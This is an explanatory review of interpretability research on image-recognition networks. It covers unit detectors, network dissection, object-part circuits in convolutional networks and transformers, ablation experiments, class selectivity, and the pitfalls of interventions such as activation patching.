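Here $n$ is the number of units that detect an object, $f$ is the object's frequency and $u$ is its usefulness. Zhou and colleagues report $r_{nf}=0.54$ and $r_{nu}=0.84$, but not $r_{fu}$, the correlation between frequency and usefulness. If $r_{fu}$ was 0.64, the partial correlation between $n$ and $f$, controlling for $u$, is almost zero, and frequency predicts detectors only because common objects are often useful. If $r_{fu}$ was 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.56, and frequency has a considerable effect of its own. So usefulness was the better predictor, but frequency may still have mattered.

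Other properties of the objects could also explain both figures. Buildings, for example, are large and vary a lot in appearance. A network might need many units to cover that variety, and the size of buildings makes them a good clue to many outdoor scenes. The number of units would then rise with usefulness even if usefulness were not the cause. A few objects with many units, such as buildings, can also have a large effect on a correlation of this kind. Showing a cause requires changing how useful an object is and checking whether its detectors change too.

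### Changing the training task

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They replaced the crowd workers with an automatic measure based on pictures in which people had outlined or labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then compared these areas with the outlines of each concept:

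$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

A unit counted as a detector if this ratio, called intersection over union, was above 0.04. That threshold is low, though they report that other thresholds did not change how the networks ranked.

Among networks with the AlexNet design, the one trained to name scenes had detectors for the most concepts. Twelve other networks, trained on tasks that need no human labels, had mostly texture detectors and few object detectors, though the detectors varied with the task. A network that learned to match video frames with sounds had some detectors for people and cars, both of which make noise. A network trained to write captions for photographs had many object detectors, as expected, since captions name objects.

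A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. Its input explains this better than its task does, because the network had to predict colour but never received any as input. Zhou, Bau and colleagues instead took the lack of colour detectors as a sign that units represent what the task requires.

In the most informative experiment, a network trained on one collection of photographs was then trained on the other. When an ImageNet network was then trained on scenes, unit 15 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as "pasture" and "corral". When a scene network was then trained on ImageNet, several of its units became dog detectors.

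In the first of these experiments, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their original concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. The waterfall unit probably kept its response to white areas and became more specific about what surrounded them. So when the task changes, the network adapts its existing detectors.

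Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, made a similar change to the labels and included a control. They trained networks on ImageNet, then added 1,000 classes, each a written word, in scripts such as French or Chinese. The control networks kept training on ImageNet alone for the same length of time. In the second-to-last layer, the control networks had an average of 4.2 units selective for a given script, while the networks that learned words had 40 to 100. Many more units responded to the script a network had learned than to unfamiliar scripts.

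The new units also carried the information that the new labels required. Detecting text is not enough to tell FORM from FROM, which differ only in the order of their letters. In the networks trained on French, 83.1 per cent of the word-selective units in that layer were sensitive to a letter's position in the word, counted from its beginning or end.

These experiments show that training determines which detectors form, but they changed both the pictures and the labels. Places contains more waterfalls than ImageNet and fewer close-ups of dogs, and the control networks were never trained on the pictures of words. Dog detectors may have disappeared because dogs were less useful for naming scenes or because they were rarer in the training pictures.

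Faces are common in ImageNet but unlabelled, and the evidence is mixed on whether training on them makes face units more selective. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that the selectivity of face units fell below its untrained level after training on ordinary ImageNet, but rose above it when the researchers added a set of face pictures. The faces already in ImageNet were therefore not enough to make the units more selective. However, a comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that unlabelled faces do help. Face units in the ordinary AlexNet responded on average 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next most effective category, compared with 1.29 times in an AlexNet trained without faces.

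Animal faces could still have helped the face-deprived network. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) found that networks could learn to tell faces from objects, and one person from another, even when their earlier training included no pictures of animals. But the researchers retrained the last layer on faces before testing this, so the result shows that features learned from objects are good enough for recognising faces, but not that a face detector had already formed.

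### Keeping the pictures the same

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, changed the labels while keeping the same kind of pictures. They generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with every combination equally common. They then trained networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour, so the three features differed only in how useful they were for the task.

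The researchers tested the upper layers with linear probes before and after training. Training made the labelled feature easier to read from these layers, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other two features became harder to read, although the probes still did better than chance. This is the clearest evidence that usefulness matters in its own right, but the probes tested whole layers, so the experiment did not show whether single units had become detectors.

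Hermann and Lampinen also found that a feature can predict the label without the network representing it clearly. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture did, they represented shape more clearly. In some layers, the less clearly represented feature was harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The same order held in an untrained network, where colour was the easiest feature to read and texture the hardest.

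Another experiment used strings of ones and zeros with one feature that was easy to compute and another that took several steps. In some cases, the easy feature suppressed the hard one even though the hard one predicted the label better. A scene network may therefore develop a detector for an easy sign of a bedroom and neglect a harder sign that is more reliable.

Frequency also has an effect. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features at once, all of them needed. After learning them all, the networks still represented some more strongly than others, partly according to how common each was in the training data. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), attributes part of this to learning order, since networks tend to represent what they learn first more strongly, and how common a feature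 is can change that order. So the 0.54 correlation with frequency in the scene network may reflect a real effect, even if usefulness accounts for most of the pattern.

A much broader comparison makes the choice of task look less important. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 vision models with various designs, training data and objectives. The researchers showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects, measured how similarly it treated every pair, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which groups some of the pictures together. Then they checked how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

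People judged that 80 per cent of the most widely shared dimensions grouped pictures at least partly by meaning, such as animals or food. Differences in training objective, training data and design did not explain which dimensions were shared. This fits the usefulness account if the same distinctions are useful for many tasks. For example, telling animals from food helps a network name objects, match captions and tell photographs apart. The dimensions that few other models shared contributed just as much to a model's similarities, but people could find no pattern in 78 per cent of them. If different tasks mainly affect these dimensions, a search for detectors with familiar names will miss much of that effect.

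## Wheels, windows and other object parts

Zhou and colleagues found more detectors for object parts in an ImageNet network than in a scene network. Part detectors alone don't show that a classifier recognises a car by finding its wheels and windows and putting them together, because that also requires later units that combine the parts in the right way.

### Matching filters to annotated parts

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested the first requirement with PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined object parts. They dropped the smallest and rarest parts, which left 105, such as a cow's muzzle and a bicycle's saddle, from 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then on object detection (locating objects as well as naming them). Its training data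 included boxes around whole objects but not around parts.

The researchers treated every local peak in a filter's activation map as a detection, with the activation as its score. The receptive field at the peak gives a square box on the photograph, usually much too large for an ear and the wrong shape for a leg. So for each pair of filter and part, they trained a small linear correction that moves and resizes the box. They counted a corrected box as right if its intersection over union with an annotated part was at least 0.4.

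They then ranked each filter's detections from strongest to weakest and calculated its average precision, which is the average of its precision as recall rises. A filter scores 100 only if it finds every example of the part before it makes any mistake.

One filter may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so the researchers also looked for good combinations. They used a genetic algorithm, which started with 200 random selections of filters and repeatedly recombined and altered the best ones, for 100 rounds. These are some results for conv5:

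| Part | Best single filter | Best combination | Filters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Cat head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cow head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Bicycle chainwheel | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

Averaged over all 105 parts, the combinations scored 9.6 in conv1, 14.4 in conv2, 19.1 in conv3, 21.1 in conv4 and 24.2 in conv5. Using all 256 conv5 filters gave only 9.2, because irrelevant filters added many false detections.

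Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its best combination of conv5 filters scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts did. For 71 parts, a combination found more than half of the examples, so in many cases the filters responded to the part but also to many other things.

Even 34 may be an overestimate. The researchers showed the network only the region around the right kind of object, so they never tested whether a wheel filter also responds to round things elsewhere in the scene, and they used photographs from the network's own training set. The box correction also raised the scores. Without it, the average for the best single conv5 filter fell from 19.0 to 6.1. With it, a conv1 filter, which covers only an 11-pixel patch and can't recognise a torso, scored 48.7 on horse torsos and 73.0 on the bodies of bottles. The torso fills much of the picture of a horse,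 so enlarging a box near the middle will often find it. High scores for small parts, such as heads and wheels, are much better evidence of a detector.

### Networks trained for different tasks

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on networks with different training. The scores are averages over all parts, using the best combinations:

| Network | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
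| AlexNet, ImageNet and then detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet classification only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scenes only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |

They concluded that a network seems to learn parts "to the degree it needs them" for its task. A scene network can recognise a beach from sand and sky, so a cow-muzzle detector is less useful to it. The classification network detected parts almost as well as the network trained for object detection, even though it was trained without bounding boxes, which suggests that parts also help in classifying whole images.

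The network trained only for detection did no better in conv5 than the scene network, even though detection should depend most on parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the PASCAL training set. These scores therefore depend on the amount and kind of training pictures as well as on the task, and the scene network differed from the others in both.

They also measured usefulness directly, by blacking out one part at a time and recording how far the score for the correct class fell. The parts that mattered more had better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65. However, larger parts also had better detectors (0.7), and blacking them out did more damage (0.87). Controlling for size with the partial-correlation formula from the previous section reduces the correlation between usefulness and detector quality to only about 0.1, so it adds little support for the claim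 that usefulness produces detectors. Small parts with good detectors are more convincing evidence. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads cover only around a fifth of the object, yet they scored around 60 and are among the parts that matter most for recognising it.

### Reading a car from the weights

None of this shows that the network assembles an object from its parts, because a wheel unit and a car unit could exist in the same network without any important connection between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for this connection in InceptionV1. They call a group of units and the weights that connect them a circuit.

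One example is a unit in the layer mixed4c that responds to cars. In the layer before it, mixed4b, the three units with the largest weights to the car unit respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Each of these connections is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity in the earlier unit raises the car unit's activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative.

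The window unit excites the car unit through positive weights in the upper part of the grid and inhibits it through negative weights in the lower part. The wheel unit has the opposite pattern. The car-body unit also excites the car unit.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what these weights do. Suppose each grid has two cells, top and bottom. The window weights are +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and the wheel weights are the reverse. The window and wheel units have an activation of 2 wherever they fire. For an upright car, the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom each contribute +2, for a total of 4. For an upside-down car, each contributes −2, so the sum is −4 and the activation is zero. Windows at the top with no wheels beneath them, as on a house, give 2.

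Suppose instead that all the weights were +1, so that the unit added up windows and wheels wherever they occurred. It would reach 4 for both the upright and the upside-down car. But this unit and the previous one would probably respond most strongly to the same photographs, since nearly all the cars in ImageNet are the right way up. We could tell the units apart only by examining their weights or testing them with unusual pictures.

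This is the main reason weights are stronger evidence than top images. The weights are part of the calculation, and they stay the same for every picture, including kinds that no collection contains. An explanation based on weights is also testable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing a weight will change.

Olah and colleagues most thoroughly studied units in an earlier layer that respond to curved lines. They built a replacement by setting all its weights by hand, following their own account of how the curve units work, and it responded much like the originals. They don't report doing this for the car unit.

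Olah and colleagues found a longer chain for dog heads, across four layers. Separate groups of units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads, and each group inhibits the other. Later units respond to a head facing either way. Between these stages, units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. The units could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced something more elaborate. Whether the network's final answer also depends on the arrangement of parts is a separate question.

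Weights make sense only to someone who already understands the units they connect, as Olah (2020) points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. If the "wheel" unit actually responds to any dark circle, the car unit combines windows with dark circles. The names of the earlier units still depend largely on top photographs and synthesised images, so they share the problems of both. Many of the published grids are also approximations. InceptionV1 often squeezes a layer into fewer channels before applying the larger filters, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the step between them that sets negative values to zero. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits this work with giving "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine, which seems a fair description of the car example.

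A large weight may also have little effect in practice, because it contributes nothing when the earlier unit is inactive. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) therefore scored connections by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by how strongly the later unit depended on it. They ran 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars through InceptionV1 and picked five units per layer. These included all four units of the original car circuit and other units that responded to cars.

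They then retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two ImageNet objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. Disabling the units with the largest weights barely changed its accuracy, as did disabling random units, but disabling the units chosen by the new score had a large effect. So the size of a weight is a poor guide to which units matter, even if its sign and position explain how one unit responds to another.

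The model spreads the car feature from mixed4c over several units in the next layer that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, rather than passing it to another dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A survey that looked only at the strongest responses of units in that next layer could miss the car feature.

### Useful parts without names

Training favours any feature that separates the classes, so there is no obvious reason why the useful features should match the parts people have words for. The lower half of a wheel, or a wing plus part of the tail, might work just as well. If so, a search based on a list of named parts will miss much of what the network uses.

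Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues examined this by starting from the filters instead of the parts. For each of the 256 conv5 filters and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures that activated the filter most and judged whether the active areas showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7 per cent of filters responded to a part of the object, 3 per cent to background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to something else, often a colour or texture. For 78 per cent, the annotators found no consistent theme.

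One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The researchers suggest that these may share a property that people don't notice. The filter may respond to them partly because all three are at the bottom of the object, but nobody has established what it detects.

The researchers also silenced each filter in turn to see how much the score for each class fell. On average, only nine of the 256 filters stood out as important for a given class. Silencing those nine together reduced the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while silencing all the others reduced it by 28.8. Of the important filters, 40 per cent responded to a part that the annotators could name. Another 30 per cent responded consistently to something else, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together, 4 per cent to background, and 18 per cent to nothing identifiable.

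These figures support both sides. About 20 per cent of the filters for named parts were important for the class, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. But most of the important filters did not correspond to a named part. For bicycles, several specialised in particular regions of the wheel. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, likewise found that the image patches with the strongest pathways through a small classifier did not always match commonly recognised parts.

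A feature can be understandable even if it has no everyday name. Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. These units puzzled them at first, but help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Such a unit counts as a failure in a tally of named parts, although its function is fairly clear.

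### Part circuits in vision transformers

The car circuit comes from one convolutional network, and Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that similar circuits form elsewhere. The closest match in a vision transformer is a circuit for curves. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. They labelled about 6,600 of these features from three transformers by hand. In one of the models, contrast features combine into line features, which combine into curve features, much as in InceptionV1.

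They also found circuits for whole objects. The feature for "freight car" in the last layer they analysed draws on earlier features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, although it isn't part of the car. The circuit for "Granny Smith" begins with features for green, adds round shapes and then round fruit, and has a feature specific to that apple only near the end.

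To test their circuits, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the class score remained when only the circuit's features were active, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Model | Circuits of features | Circuits of single units |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with ImageNet labels | 94.1% | 61.4% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 85.1% | 42.8% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% |

This is better evidence than a diagram of weights alone that the features affect the result. However, the method averages each feature over all positions in the image, so it can show that wheels contribute to "freight car", but not that they have to be underneath. Features in the middle layers were also harder to interpret than early or late ones. Some responded to the gap between two objects, for example, and a list of named parts leaves such features out.

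Other circuits in recent networks follow properties instead of parts. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) used a photograph of a peacock to trace a circuit in a convolutional network, from units that respond to broad areas of blue to units that respond to blue patterns on decorative objects. They used a cauliflower to trace another circuit, in a transformer, whose units responded to balls, flowers and other round things. Their method links two units only if silencing the earlier one weakens the later one's response and many of the same images activate both most strongly. The second condition favours links between units that respond to similar things, so the method may miss places where different parts combine to form something new.

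Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, argue that earlier work on vision circuits showed which information a network encodes, but not how it travels through the network. They compared photographs with copies that had the object erased, to find the connections a transformer needs to recognise a class. Their circuits preserve the model's performance with up to ten times fewer connections than earlier methods. But these connections run between whole attention heads and processing blocks, none of which has a label such as "wheel", so the result doesn't show whether the model recognises objects by combining their parts.

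In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) recovered something much closer to a list of parts for a transformer's decisions about school buses. They learned to divide images into recurring regions without part labels, using only the transformer's activity and decisions. Six kinds of region counted in favour of "school bus": roof signs and lights, rows of windows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass, and the road beneath the bus. Each earns points if it covers enough of the image, and an image needs at least five points to count as a school bus. One bus earned 14 points, while an ambulance earned 2, for its wheels.

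The wheel regions appeared in 78 per cent of pictures of other road vehicles, but in under 1 per cent of random pictures without a school bus. Wheels therefore help distinguish vehicles from everything else, but do little to distinguish a school bus from an ambulance.

Across 20 randomly chosen classes, these scorecards agreed with the transformer 98.4 per cent of the time, giving equal weight to the pictures it accepted and those it rejected. But most of the rejected pictures were easy cases. When the comparison pictures came from the five classes most similar to the target in the network's last layer, agreement fell to 85 per cent for school buses and 67 per cent for beagles. Tredowicz and colleagues don't claim to have found the transformer's mechanism. Their scorecard uses only the area of each region, so a bus with its wheels above its windows would score the same as a normal bus.

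## Removing detectors to see whether decisions depend on them

Wheels count towards "school bus" in a scorecard that imitates a transformer, but this doesn't show that a wheel detector inside the transformer affects its answer. Switching detectors off is a more direct test. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, trained on Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene. It was right 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.27 per cent for guessing. The researchers labelled its units by what they respond to, then removed some and checked which scenes the network could no longer recognise.

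### Labelling units by network dissection

The labels came from network dissection, the automatic method described earlier, which uses intersection over union (IoU) to score how well the area where a unit fires matches the outlines of each concept. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as firing wherever its activation was in its top 1 per cent across all positions in all photographs. A separate program, trained to outline objects, replaced human annotators in marking where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. Each unit was labelled with the concept that gave the highest IoU, but it counted as a detector only if that score was at least 4 per cent.

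Precision or recall alone would not be enough to identify the right label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on all pets (cats and dogs) and nothing else. Its recall for "dog" is perfect because it fires on every dog, and its precision for "animal" is perfect because it fires only on animals. Its IoU is 1 only for "pet".

A cut-off of 4 per cent is stricter than it sounds, because the fixed threshold limits how high a score can go. Each unit has to fire on 1 per cent of the total picture area. If a concept covers only 0.1 per cent of that area, even a unit that covers the concept completely can score no more than 10 per cent. If a concept covers 20 per cent of the area, as sky might, a unit that fires on nothing else can score no more than 5 per cent. The score therefore depends on how common and how large the concept is, as well as on how selective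 the unit is.

The list of concepts and the outlines also limit how accurate the labels can be. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection*, where they asked raters to judge the labels for units that people found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. The 2020 version adds considerable errors from the outlining program, whose outlines of objects had an average IoU of only 23.4 per cent when tested.

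Bau and colleagues found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Two layers earlier, they found detectors for only 28 kinds of object but 25 object parts. Some concepts had several detector units.

Unit 150 detects aeroplanes. Five of the scene classes relate to aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar", but none of their labels names an aeroplane and their pictures don't always contain one. The unit's IoU was 9.0 per cent. For a clearer test, the researchers used it to pick out the "airliner" and "warplane" pictures in ImageNet, a collection the network had not been trained on. Accepting pictures in which the unit's highest activation passed a single threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, the average of the share of aeroplane pictures accepted and the share of other pictures rejected.

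That is impressive for one unit without aeroplane labels, but the unit is still far from a reliable aeroplane detector. Aeroplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit missed 14.4 per cent of them and wrongly accepted the same share of everything else, only about one in 85 of the pictures it accepted would show an aeroplane.

### Removing the units behind "ski resort"

To find out which units the network needs to recognize a type of scene, Bau and colleagues set each unit's output to zero in turn, without retraining the network. The four units whose removal most impaired recognition of ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole groups of units and measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes.

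| Units left in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes (%) | All 365 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0 | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

Removing 20 units cut the network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it went from recognising about 63 per cent of ski resorts to recognising about 7 per cent. Average accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 points, but across 365 equally common classes that is a total loss of about 256 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those, so the removal must have reduced accuracy on other scenes too.

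The pattern was similar for the other scenes. When the researchers removed the 20 units most important to each class, balanced accuracy for that class fell to 53.0 per cent on average. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured accuracy on validation pictures, so the result isn't due to picking units that happened to matter for the validation pictures.

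But Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect, regardless of what they responded to. The experiment therefore shows that recognising a ski resort depends on a small number of units, but not that it depends on detectors for snow or mountains. The labels of the top four units fit the scene well, although it's easy to connect a label to a scene after the fact. They also found that units important to many classes matched their concepts better than units important to one class or none. This links importance with detectors in general, but it doesn't test whether a decision depends on detectors for a particular concept.

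To test whether a network depends on a detector, one has to choose units by what they respond to, then see what removing them damages. Bau and colleagues did this with a generator, a network that produces pictures instead of classifying them. Their generator produced pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while the buildings stayed intact.

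In the experiment on face and word units described earlier, Prince and colleagues silenced groups of units in an image recognition network. They chose the units using a separate set of pictures, without looking at how the units affected recognition. The more strongly an ImageNet class had activated a group in the intact network, the more the network's accuracy on that class fell when they silenced the group, with an average correlation of −0.57. When they silenced only the face units in the five convolutional layers, the next layer's response to faces fell much more than its response to other things. So the later face response depends at least partly on the earlier one.

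Bau and colleagues found further evidence without removing any units, using adversarial images, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. When an alteration changed the network's answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom", activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class and to the false one.

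### Whether selective units matter more than others

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had already reported a result that seems to contradict this. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high if the unit's average response is much stronger for one class than for the rest. Then they removed units one at a time to see whether removing the selective ones reduced overall performance more.

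The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, although this came mostly from the early layers. Removing highly selective units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units, or through images synthesised for them, may be misleading.

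Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test on AlexNet and another network, and measured accuracy for each class separately. They confirmed that removing any single unit hardly changes overall accuracy. But removing a unit that responds to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom", while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points.

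The largest of 365 changes will always look large next to the average, so Zhou and colleagues' figures need a comparison. When they removed random weighted combinations of units instead of single units, the most affected classes lost less accuracy. They also removed the units most important to a class one after another. Removing five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

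The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose removing unit A lowers the accuracy of one class out of 365 by 50 points, and removing unit B lowers every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by 0.5 without B, so B seems more than three times as important. But A is 100 times as important if measured by the drop in the worst-hit class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found both kinds of unit, as well as some that made no difference to any class.

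Morcos and colleagues found that selective units do not contribute more to average performance, but Zhou and colleagues found that particular classes often depend on particular units. The results for individual classes are the better test of Yosinski and colleagues' claim, which concerns partial information that may help with only a few classes. In those results, removing more selective units did tend to cause larger losses for the worst-hit class.

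Zhou and colleagues describe a unit in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet that is similar to the text detectors of 2015. It responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it significantly reduced accuracy for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", three classes that have little in common except that the objects often carry lettering. This is good evidence that the network uses the unit as a partial clue, though the unit might respond to the white background as much as to the letters.

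Removal can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\alpha\,\bar S$$

where $\bar S$ is the average class selectivity of the units, leaving out the output layer. With a negative $\alpha$, training penalises selectivity, and with a positive one it rewards it.

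In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent when a penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it declined only when selectivity fell further. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only about 2 points when selectivity was reduced to about a twentieth of its normal level. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, to as low as about 25 per cent on Tiny ImageNet.

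The penalty might have spread class selectivity over several units instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply been spread across units. In the last two, where object detectors are most common, the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed.

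A network can depend on class-selective units that it would not have needed if it had been trained differently. Their importance may also depend on the stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

These results don't show that networks can do without detectors for faces, text or wheels. A unit that responds to every wheel is active for cars, buses and bicycles, so it may have low class selectivity even if it is an excellent wheel detector. A penalty on class selectivity might not suppress such a unit, and might even encourage it. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features, and that their conclusions may not apply to that kind of selectivity.

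### What removal can't show

Removing a component can have a large and specific effect without revealing what the component does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied the methods of brain research to a computer chip that ran old video games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but those transistors do simple jobs such as adding numbers, which that game happens to need in a way the others don't. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be a mistake. A list of damaged classes would likewise fit many explanations without evidence about what activates the unit. The case for the bed unit is stronger because separate evidence indicates that it responds to beds, and the classes that suffered are scenes with beds.

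Setting a unit to zero may also put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the unit's information but also gives the later layers a value they have never received, and the damage includes both effects. An alternative is to replace the activation with its average, but Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that many units are inactive for most images, so zero is an ordinary value for them.

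*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\text{network with the component fixed at } a)\big]$$

One way to remove a component is to replace its output with the constant that gives the smallest loss. No other method that removes all of the component's information, such as using zero, the average or a value from another image, gives a smaller loss. Any remaining damage therefore can't be caused by a badly chosen constant.

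A value that is normal for one unit may still be abnormal in combination with the values of other units. Zero is normal for a snow unit, but not when the other units are responding to a snowy slope. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this can happen. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius $r$ around zero, and one image gives $(r,0)$ while another gives $(0,r)$. Combining the first unit's value from the first image with the second unit's value from the second gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41$r$ from its centre.

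This also affects activation patching, a newer alternative to removal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the researcher copies one component's activation from an image of a vacuum cleaner into the network while it processes a different picture. If the score for "vacuum cleaner" then rises enough to change the answer, the copied activation pushes the network towards that class. The copied activation is natural because it comes from a real image, but its combination with the rest of the network's activations may not be.

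Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if the later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. In the pernicious case, the network may give the answer the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. Two common measures of how far an activation was from natural ones were poor at identifying these cases, and on one task they did worse than chance for every model.

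Their alternative is to keep the later units within the ranges they show on natural inputs and measure how much of the decision remains. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on activity outside those ranges. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did when the researchers deliberately kept the intervention away from the directions the model normally uses. These are language models, and the figures may differ for image classifiers. The test was also much less reliable when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural. Silencing a snow unit on a picture of a ski slope could produce such a combination.

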